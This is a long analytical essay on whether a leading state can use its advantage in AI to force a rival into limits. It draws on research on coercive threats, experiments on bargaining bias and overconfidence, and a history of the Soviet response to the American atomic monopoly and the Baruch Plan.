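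Suppose a challenger has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 100 in a war that would cost each side 10. The target expects nothing from fighting (10 minus 10), so it would lose nothing by conceding the whole prize if that had no further consequences. If giving in would encourage further demands that cost it another 15, however, it will insist on keeping at least 15. The challenger expects 80 from a war (90 minus 10), so both sides would prefer a deal that gives the challenger between 80 and 85. A challenger that overlooks the target's fear of further demands will demand the whole 100, and the target will fight.

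In this example, both sides agree about relative strength but disagree about what a concession would lead to. A larger military advantage does not correct the mistake. It may make the fear of further demands more reasonable, since a stronger challenger is better able to make them later.

Sechser illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. The Soviet Union wanted Finnish territory near Leningrad and a naval base at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland, and offered a larger but less valuable area of its own land in exchange. Finland was heavily outnumbered, but its leaders feared that the first demands would lead to others. In weeks of negotiations they made only small concessions, and the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November.

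That same autumn, the Soviet Union also made demands on Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three accepted Soviet bases on their territory, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following year. Finland, which refused, lost the war and more land than Stalin had first asked for, but it remained independent. A count of agreements would treat the three Baltic cases as successes for overwhelming superiority and Finland as a failure, even though those three cases most justify the Finns' suspicion.

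Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that threats generally succeed only if the target believes both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will bring restraint. A target that expects the same treatment either way has no reason to comply. They argue that the target's belief in restraint depends on the power of the side making the threat and on its reputation for restraint. Power makes the punishment more credible, but a leader that relies on power alone may leave its rival convinced that giving in will not help.

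### Threats, deterrence and AI limits

Which historical record is relevant depends on what an AI treaty would require. Sechser counts a demand to undo something already under way as a compellent threat, but not a demand to refrain from a future action. He excludes Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States, for example, because American troops had not yet crossed into North Korea. By the same rule, a demand that China close a working data centre would be compellent, and a demand that it not build one would be deterrent.

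Deterrence has a somewhat better record. Sechser cites Paul Huth's estimate that threats to protect another country from attack succeeded about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic's estimate of 50% for such threats among great powers. He regards the difference from his own 41% as tentative, because a rigorous comparison would have to examine the conditions that lead states to make each kind of threat and correct for selection effects. But there are good reasons to expect people to resist giving up something they have more than going without something they never had. If that holds for AI, waiting for an unmistakable lead could make agreement harder, because by the time the leader makes its offer, the follower may have large data centres, trained models and whole industries to protect.

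The historical targets were also mostly much smaller countries than China. Sechser's data contain 242 pairs of states when each challenger is counted separately, and in only 20 of them does one major power threaten another. One of the 20 is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was unusually similar to an arms control negotiation. The Americans had a large lead in nuclear weapons and wanted the Soviets to remove missiles from Cuba. Attorney General Robert Kennedy delivered the most explicit threat to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised at the same meeting that American missiles would also leave Turkey. President Kennedy had already offered a pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles were removed. The Soviets removed them, but the United States had offered both a concession and an assurance, so the case does not show that its nuclear lead alone would have been enough.

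The demand in Cuba was also easier to satisfy than most limits on AI would be. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving on ships, and the Soviets could not secretly put them back overnight. A limit on AI development would require the follower to comply every day for years, long after the moment of weakness that made it agree. Sechser's data record whether a target met a demand, so they are a poor guide to how long such an agreement would last.

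## What experiments show about judging relative strength

Experimenters control what each side knows, so they can tell whether two sides disagree because they have different information or because they read the same facts differently. Historians can rarely tell which of these explains a disagreement between governments. Most of the volunteers in these experiments are students playing for a few dollars or a course grade, so the results are a better guide to how people judge evidence than to how governments do.

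### Confidence in war games

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues had 200 people play the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamond deposits. Before the game, each player predicted their own rank, from 1 (best) to 200. Unbiased predictions would have averaged about 100. Players who made unprovoked attacks had predicted an average rank of 60, compared with 75 for those who avoided war. The players who predicted the highest ranks for themselves tended to get the worst results.

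*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) adds that only the men in that experiment were overconfident, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. But some players may have attacked because they wanted to win a game, so the follow-up used more realistic crises. It asked 130 men at a Californian university how they would respond, as US president, to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. They could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive options.

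The follow-up measures confidence, not overconfidence, because nobody can say whether a policy in an imaginary crisis would have worked. The men also rated a policy they had chosen themselves, so some may have become confident because they had decided to attack. Neither experiment shows what happens when two opponents study the same evidence.

### One case file, two predictions

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of volunteers negotiated a settlement based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One volunteer played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony. They knew that a judge had read those pages too, and that the judge's award would apply if they failed to settle. Each predicted the award, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and then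 they had 30 minutes to negotiate. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. Volunteers received or paid $1 for every $10,000 in the case.

The judge's award is like the outcome of a war, and the fees are like the losses from fighting. Some volunteers learned their role before reading the file, while others learned it only after they had read the file and predicted the award. Those who knew their role from the start disagreed much more about the award, and over a quarter of their pairs failed to settle.

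In his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains why it matters whether volunteers learn their role before or after judging the testimony. It is easier to slant new information than to change an existing unbiased estimate. A volunteer who already knows she is the motorcyclist gives more weight to testimony that helps the motorcyclist, while one who learns this later has already judged the testimony as an outsider. Autor notes that the order made no apparent difference to settlement once the researchers allowed for differences in the two sides' perceptions. This suggests that the order affected the bargaining mainly by changing what people believed.

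Officials know which country they work for before they read anything about its AI. Testers could get closer to the late-role condition, in which participants learned their role only after reading the materials, by scoring AI models without knowing who built them.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then looked for a remedy that would work on people who already knew which side they were on. They gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

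| Experiment | Condition | Average gap between the two predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Learned role before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| 1995 | Learned role after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
| 1997 | Learned role before reading | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997 | Learned role before reading, then listed own weaknesses | $4,676 | 4% |

Across both conditions in 1997, the average gap was $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. By Fearon's arithmetic, even the larger gap leaves room for a deal at the start, because going to the judge would cost the two sides a combined $50,000 in fees. But that room shrinks as the talks go on, because a settlement saves only the fees not yet paid. After four failed rounds, most of the fees have been paid, so a gap of $41,800 is too wide. People may also refuse a profitable settlement because they think it is unfair.

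Listing weaknesses seems to have made students more realistic and more willing to settle. In pairs that did this, the gap between their predictions was no longer clearly related to how long they took to settle. Some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted, since the instructions warned that people often overlook the weaknesses in their case. But a warning alone had failed in the team's earlier research, where volunteers who heard about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune.

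Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers and got largely similar results. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found the same kind of bias on a legal question with no money at stake. In a class exercise, 391 law students acted as counsel or justices in a mock Supreme Court argument and then predicted who would win the real case. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most students had learned their role less than an hour earlier. Reminding some students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

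More information can make negotiators more biased about what is fair. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had students negotiate under the threat of a strike that would hurt both sides. The more the students' views of a fair outcome favoured their own side, the longer the strikes lasted. More background information made this bias worse, perhaps because each side had more facts to choose from. The bias was also worse when a strike would hurt one side more than the other. Asymmetry may therefore not make the terms of an agreement obvious, since each negotiator can find a different reason why an unequal situation favours their own proposal.

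### Officials, lawyers and school boards

Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would correct these errors. A lawyer who loses a case can blame the judge, and it may take many losses before she questions her own forecasts. Governments have fewer chances to learn, because they fight far fewer wars than lawyers try cases.

The largest study of officials supports this doubt. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly everyone enrolled in the courses he studied. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true less than 60% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong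 more than a quarter of the time.

The officials did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out this knowledge. Friedman scored each official by the average squared difference between their estimates and the truth, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials scored worse than 0.25.

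The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they saw was true. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100%, but over 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110% on average.

If officials in two rival capitals made the same error about who would win a conflict, their estimates of their own side's chances would add up to 110%, a mutual optimism of 10 points, even if they had identical information. That would rule out a deal if the combined losses from fighting were less than a tenth of the value of what they were fighting over. The officials in the experiment had no side to defend, and loyalty to a government might add to the error.

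The survey included nobody from China. It also measured quick intuitions, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions, but a first impression can influence a longer analysis. Friedman finds mixed evidence on whether discussion helps. Groups with diverse views sometimes correct their members' errors, while like-minded groups can become more extreme.

Lawyers in real cases have far more at stake than volunteers. Kiser, Asher and McShane, in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied 2,054 cases in which both sides rejected a settlement and went to trial or arbitration. About 61% of plaintiffs did no better than the offer they had refused, and 24% of defendants paid more than they could have settled for. These mistakes cost defendants over $1 million on average, compared with about $43,000 for plaintiffs.

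Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $100,000 can sensibly refuse $35,000 if legal fees are small, even though they will win nothing six times out of ten. The study also left out everyone who settled, and only about 5% of American lawsuits reach trial. So although professionals in the study often rejected offers that turned out better than going to trial, the results can't show how often professionals in general are too optimistic.

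*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of wage talks in Pennsylvania that avoids part of this problem by asking both sides. Teachers' unions and school boards each tended to compare themselves with districts that supported their own position on pay, and disagreement over these comparisons was associated with strikes. Governments negotiating over AI could choose benchmarks in the same way. One could point to tests of scientific reasoning and the other to the number of factories using AI, without either misreporting anything. The field study was not an experiment, though, so a union preparing to strike may have chosen its comparisons to justify the strike.

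### Why the estimates go wrong

People can be overconfident even when they have nothing to gain. Friedman thinks they give a statement too much credit because they find it easier to imagine how it could be true than how it could be false. A brief warning reduces this error. Officials who spent two minutes before the survey reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme estimates. Warnings did not help litigants and law students, who had a side, so the errors that come from taking a side may be harder to correct. The difference may also be due to the warnings themselves, since only the officials saw a graph of other people's mistakes.

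Motivated misperception occurs when people believe what their goals require. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *War and Misperception* (1988) that leaders who feel they must act may persuade themselves that their policy will work. In 1941 Japan's leaders thought the alternative to war was giving up their position in Asia, and they came to believe that the United States would settle for a limited war. Evidence of American strength could not easily correct this belief, because it came from the leaders' dislike of the alternative. If Jervis is right, the side that leads in AI might do more to make its rival realistic by offering tolerable terms than by demonstrating better models.

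Debs's model of the Pacific War explains the same Japanese hope as a reasonable gamble by a weaker state, without any bias. The case-file experiments do not decide between the two accounts, because volunteers had a side but could also earn a bonus for accurate predictions. Spamann notes research in which the bias continued after people had given up their role and had no reason left to favour it. He thinks this fits better with a tendency to fit all the evidence into one consistent story, which people might acquire from their role and keep even when it no longer serves them.

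An organisation can also mislead its leader even when nobody in it is overconfident. Suppose a weapons programme runs 16 tests, and half of them fail. The engineers report all eight successes but only four failures, and their managers pass on the successes and two of the failures. The minister hears about eight successes in ten tests and concludes that the success rate is 80%. In *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (2002), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that organisations avoid honest evaluation because it threatens the jobs and status of the people in charge. None of the experiments above included staff who could hide bad news from a leader, so they don't test this explanation.

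In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera makes false optimism central to his theory of war. Like Blainey, he argues that governments are more likely to fight when they exaggerate their chances of winning. He also argues that when attacking first brings an advantage, states hide their strength to avoid provoking an attack, and this secrecy makes their rivals too optimistic. He proposes transparency as the remedy, but the case-file experiments suggest that it would help less than he hopes, because negotiators who saw identical evidence still disagreed.

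Rationalists such as Fearon reply that what looks like bias may be private information. A leader who expected to win and then lost may have had good reasons for confidence that historians cannot see. *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, showed that most governments can think they are stronger than average without any of them being irrational. Suppose half of all armies are strong, and an exercise goes wrong for 40% of the weak armies and none of the strong ones. Then 80% of governments see no failure, and each of them is right to think its army has a 62.5% chance of being strong.

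In that example, though, the average estimate is correct, because the other 20% know their armies are weak. Rational people's estimates should not be too high on average, but the war gamers and Friedman's officials overestimated on average. Rationalists find the litigants even harder to explain, because both sides knew they had the same 27 pages. Private information may well account for some historical cases of optimism, but people can disagree without it.

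### Obvious power and broken promises

Experiments have also tested what happens when power is unequal and nobody disputes it. McAdams (1998), in *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, describes one that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran in 1982. Two students saw a list of possible payments, and a coin toss decided which of them could choose from it alone. In one version, the chooser could take $12 and leave the other student with nothing. Another option paid the pair $14 in total. They could agree to divide this money however they liked by signing a form that the experimenters would enforce. The other student could not stop the chooser from taking the $12, and the enforcement meant that the chooser could safely make a deal.

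Of 24 pairs of students, 23 chose the option with the largest combined payment. When students could see only their own payments but were free to talk, 19 of 20 pairs still did so. In a more complicated version, three people had limited information and two of them shared control, and only nine of 15 groups found the best option. When Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee ran a similar experiment without letting one student pay the other, none of 12 decisions produced the largest total. Students could therefore agree despite an obvious asymmetry, but they needed a way to share the gains.

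Players in the earlier experiments also had an experimenter to enforce the deal, and their relative power never changed. Dustin Tingley removed these advantages in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). His players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength shifted, and he varied the chance of another round. A longer expected future led to more wasteful outcomes, as the theory predicted, although in many other experiments people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. A player who is about to become weaker has more to lose from a broken promise when many rounds remain.

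Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) compared the two main explanations for war: commitment problems, where the sides can't make binding promises, and private information, where one side knows something the other doesn't. Commitment problems sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was shifting, conflict was not significantly more common with private information than without it. In this comparison, then, commitment problems were the larger obstacle to agreement. If the same is true of AI, showing a rival exactly how far behind it is would leave that obstacle in place.

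In Quek's experiment, private information meant facts that the experimenter gave to one player and withheld from another. The experiment did not test the biased reading of shared facts that kept Babcock's litigants from agreeing, and no experiment here compares that bias with a commitment problem. Laboratory players can also learn from the rules how and when power will shift, while governments have to forecast it. Friedman's officials were even more overconfident about the future than about the present.

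## How the Soviet Union responded to the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Of all past technological leads, the American atomic monopoly most resembles the one Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain in AI. From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The American lead was clear, because its aircraft had destroyed two Japanese cities with one bomb each. The United States offered to eventually give up its bombs if other countries accepted international control. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and built its own bomb.

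### From Potsdam to London

The first atomic test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the day before American, British and Soviet leaders opened the Potsdam conference. On 22 July Winston Churchill told the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that President Truman had seemed "much fortified" the day before and had flatly rejected several Soviet demands. According to Stimson's diary, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note* on the conversation, Churchill understood why once he had read the report on the test.

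On 24 July 1945 Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. He already knew about the project from his spies, though Churchill, who was watching, was sure he had not understood. Marshal Zhukov later recalled Stalin talking that evening about getting Soviet scientists to work faster. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb.

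American officials disagreed about how to use their advantage. On 11 September Stimson urged Truman to approach the Russians directly about controlling the bomb. He warned that their distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". Secretary of State James Byrnes preferred to wait. According to State Department minutes from October, he had begged Stimson not to recommend that the president's message to Congress raise international consultation.

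Byrnes spent most of September in London, where the wartime allies were negotiating peace treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria and other defeated countries. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, jokingly asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes answered that southerners carried their artillery in their pockets, and that he would pull out the bomb if Molotov did not stop stalling.

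The bomb clearly did not make Molotov give way. He wanted the Americans to recognise the governments of Romania and Bulgaria and to accept an Allied control council in Japan. On 28 September, in *Molotov telegram to Stalin* (1945), he agreed with Stalin that letting the conference fail would be better than making significant concessions. He thought Byrnes wanted to show a success, and that this gave the Soviet side a way to put pressure on him. The conference ended without agreement a few days later. The telegram does not mention the bomb, so it cannot show whether the bomb made Molotov more stubborn.

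In December the same ministers met in Moscow and this time agreed. Byrnes accepted small changes to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, the Soviets accepted a minor role in Japan, and both sides supported a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American monopoly was as complete as it had been in September, but the terms had changed.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, proposed a way to control the bomb. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's own uranium plant was peaceful, because running one would itself break the rules.

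Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the UN commission on 14 June. Baruch made it harsher. He wanted set penalties for violations, and he wanted to stop any country from using its Security Council veto to escape them. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, notes that Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately avoided both issues. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would scrap its bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

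This sequence created a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium industry to foreigners and stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. If the Americans then found a reason not to finish disarming, they would have kept their monopoly and learned where the Soviet plants were.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the American order by putting disarmament before inspection. All countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. Like the American plan, this asked the other side to take the risk first, because only the United States had weapons to destroy and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

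In July 1946 the Americans demonstrated the bomb to Soviet observers by exploding two of their roughly nine bombs among old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The first bomb missed its aiming point and sank only five of more than 70 target ships, so the test may have made the weapon seem less formidable than Hiroshima had.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's files to describe the rest of the negotiations. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject any verification. Molotov then suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. This was a real change, but it would have kept the inspectors under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a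 veto.

On 31 December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued into 1948 without result. By then the Americans and British favoured national quotas for atomic production. A Soviet directive in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* called quotas useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

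### How many bombs the Americans had

Everybody could see the American lead, but it consisted of very few weapons. The US government kept the numbers secret until 1993, when it released figures for 1946 to 1961 (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts. The difference may be partly due to timing, since the official figure for 1947 is for June. The last column shows when the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb.

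| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | CIA's latest estimate of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | none yet |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | unchanged until the Soviet test on 29 August |

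Even these figures exaggerate what the Americans could have used at short notice. In early 1947 none of the bombs was fully assembled. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, describes the model that entered the stockpile that spring as too large and heavy, slow to assemble and weak in the tail. Each bomb also needed a specially modified B-29 bomber. In mid-1948 the air force had about 30 of these, all in one unit in New Mexico.

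American planners thought a war would require far more bombs than the country had. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the army air forces asked in September 1945 for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, when there was material for one or two. By either count in the table, the stockpile did not reach 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

The Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe. Within five months of Japan's surrender, the US Army had shrunk from eight million people to half that, and the navy had lost more than half its wartime manpower, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The Americans were therefore far ahead in one weapon but not obviously stronger overall. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, they would not give up the bomb without adequate controls, partly because they feared Soviet troops in Europe.

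Few Americans knew how small the American stockpile was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed the bombs, asked in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He complained that only a few officials and senior officers knew the answer. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) reproduces the speech.

### What Moscow knew

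Soviet leaders knew much more about the American programme than the Americans knew about the Soviet one. During the war, Soviet intelligence obtained a copy of the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Holloway thinks the source was almost certainly the British official John Cairncross, according to The New York Review of Books. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He later supplied figures for American production of uranium-235 and plutonium, which Soviet scientists could use to roughly estimate the number of American bombs.

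According to the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, wrote requests to Soviet intelligence for the technical information he needed, and only he and a few colleagues could judge what came back. The espionage probably saved one or two years, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium, which took until 1949.

The Americans had no comparable source in Moscow. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), analysts based their mistaken forecasts on the timetable of the American project and on prewar geological surveys that suggested the Soviet Union had little good uranium. In fact, Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

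Better evidence had reached the analysts by January 1947. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore for that, and kept their forecast.

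The two governments agreed that the United States was ahead but disagreed about how long the lead would last. In October 1946 the CIA thought the monopoly would last another four to seven years. A Soviet decree that June had called for a bomb test by the start of 1948. That target was too early, but it was closer to the actual test date than 1953, the end of the CIA's range. American officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to improve on Baruch's terms, and Soviet officials had little reason to accept those terms if they expected it to end within two years.

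### The Berlin blockade and the Soviet test

On 24 June 1948 the Soviets closed the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, where about two million people lived. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs at the time, and the Soviets had none. In July Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. Newspapers treated them as atomic bombers, although none could carry an atomic bomb.

The Soviets lifted the blockade only in May 1949, after American and British aircraft had supplied the city through the winter and shown that they could continue. In return, the Western powers ended their own restrictions on trade with the Soviet zone and agreed to another meeting of foreign ministers. The B-29s may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the supply planes, but he kept up the blockade for ten months after the bombers arrived. The success of the airlift explains the timing of the settlement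 better than the atomic monopoly does.

On 24 August 1949, the CIA repeated its forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one five days later. The historian William Burr recounts that on 9 September the director of the CIA gave Truman a report of unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific, and that the report's first hypothesis was an explosion in Asia. Stalin had not announced the test, but Truman made it public two weeks after receiving the report.

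Soviet statements were a poor guide to Soviet progress toward a bomb throughout this period. In November 1947 Molotov announced that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist, which sounded like a claim to have one. The Soviets did not test a bomb until almost two years later, and they did not announce the test.

### Why the lead bought no agreement

Stalin may have thought the bomb too weak to decide a war. In September 1946, in written answers to Alexander Werth, the Moscow correspondent of the *Sunday Times*, he called atomic bombs a means of "frightening those who have weak nerves" and said they could not determine the outcome of a war (Stalin 1946, *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth*). He had said much the same to the Polish communist Władysław Gomułka in November 1945, in a conversation that Americans were not meant to hear. The Soviet press also played down the bomb.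 According to Time's *First Atomic Returns*, *Izvestia* denied that the bomb had made Japan surrender and credited the Soviet declaration of war instead.

This view was reasonable at the time. The Soviet Union had survived the loss of some 27 million people and much of its industry in the war with Germany. In May 1949 an American military study concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not by themselves make the country surrender.

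But a leader who feared the bomb and wanted to hide his fear would have said the same things to Werth, and perhaps to a foreign communist too. Stalin started the crash programme while much of his country was in ruins, which suggests that he took the bomb very seriously. In January 1948 he spoke admiringly of its power to the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas. He could have changed his mind between 1945 and 1948, or told each guest what suited him. He may also have dismissed the bomb because he could not yet match it, which would be motivated misperception.

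If Stalin was hiding his fear, the American lead made concessions harder, because giving way soon after Hiroshima would have shown that the bomb worked as a threat. Molotov's behaviour in London fits this explanation, as does Holloway's judgement in his Wilson Center essay that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. However, no document records Stalin saying that he was pretending, and Molotov had ordinary reasons to resist Byrnes over Romania and Japan.

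There is better evidence that Stalin expected to catch up. He told Werth that the monopoly could not last long, and he acted accordingly, having obtained the American design from Fuchs and ordered his scientists to build it. American experts also expected the lead to be temporary. U.S. State Department minutes from October 1945 record the scientists' unanimous view that the secret would last only five to 15 years. But Stalin's confidence probably varied. A 1948 American intelligence report, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, described "the highest Soviet authority" as seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. Stalin did not become more willing to accept American terms that year.

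There is also good evidence that the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan itself. In October 1946 Molotov publicly condemned it as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), a Russian account, says the Soviet Union would not allow inspection while only the United States had the bomb, or accept a commission that bypassed the Security Council. The order of steps in Baruch's proposal gave Soviet officials a sound reason for this objection, which they maintained in private instructions as well as in speeches.

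Even a fairer plan might have failed. Holloway's Wilson Center essay quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he had no doubt Stalin would have gone ahead with a Soviet bomb, because Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones. This is an old man's recollection, published by his son, but Gromyko had conducted the negotiations. If he was right, neither side would have believed any promise to disarm, and changing the voting rules would not have solved that.

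The four explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about what a larger lead would have achieved. If Stalin thought the bomb weak, an arsenal of 500 might have changed his mind. If he expected to catch up, the Americans would have needed a lead that he believed would last. If he was afraid of looking frightened or of being permanently inferior, more bombs would not have helped and might have made both fears worse. The strongest evidence supports his expectation of catching up and his distrust of the plan. A clearer American demonstration of the bomb's power would have addressed neither.

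### Did the monopoly restrain Stalin?

A lead can discourage a rival from attacking without persuading it to sign an agreement. Stalin avoided war with the West throughout these years, which defenders of the monopoly can cite as evidence that it deterred him. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 under American pressure, and he did not use force to stop the Berlin airlift. He approved the North Korean invasion of the South only in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. According to a Soviet record of his talks with Kim Il Sung that April, he mentioned the Soviet bomb as one reason the Americans were less likely to intervene.

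Stalin also mentioned the communist victory in China and his new alliance with it, so the record does not show that the bomb was decisive. It is also not clear that he would have attacked Western Europe if the Americans had no bombs. The Soviet Union was exhausted, and the CIA's analysts consistently judged that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway concludes that the American bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, because it feared starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, because it feared seeming weak. This would explain why the Soviet Union was restrained over Berlin but stubborn in London. The pattern also resembles the record of threats, in which demands to refrain from an action have succeeded somewhat more often than demands to undo one. The Baruch Plan was closer to the second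 kind, since it asked Stalin to abandon a programme he had already started.

### The bargains that came later

The nonproliferation bargain that Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent came after the monopoly had ended. When governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, France and China had it too. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together, because both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They first limited their own long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were close to equal.

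Stafford and Trager nevertheless see the treaty as evidence that a leader can persuade other countries to hold back by sharing technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason that countries such as Egypt and Ukraine have gone without them, although they accept that alliances also mattered and that some critics think the help spread weapons technology. As with Argentina and Brazil, though, neither Egypt nor Ukraine was the leader's main rival.

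Stafford and Trager's explanation of why sharing can work is more useful for AI than the count of countries. A leader that pays its follower in money will stop paying once the follower is too far behind to resume the race, and the follower can foresee this. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the follower stays close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Under Baruch's plan, by contrast, the Soviets would have given up their means of catching up before the Americans gave up anything comparable.

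### How far the case applies to AI

Nine bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union, and Aschenbrenner has a much larger advantage in mind. A state that could disarm its rival at will might get a different answer than Truman did. But Truman made his offer while the American stockpile was still growing and the lead was not yet decisive, and Stalin used the time to build a bomb. An AI leader that negotiates before its advantage is overwhelming would give its rival a similar opportunity.

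Hiroshima showed everyone that the bomb worked, but the size of the American stockpile stayed secret. With AI, outsiders can measure a publicly released model fairly well, but no comparable event has shown what superintelligence would do in a war. A Chinese government that doubted the value of superintelligence would therefore have better grounds than Stalin had for doubting the bomb in 1946. Theft could also end an AI lead faster. The Soviets needed four years to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb, whereas a thief who copied a finished model could run it as soon as they had enough suitable chips.

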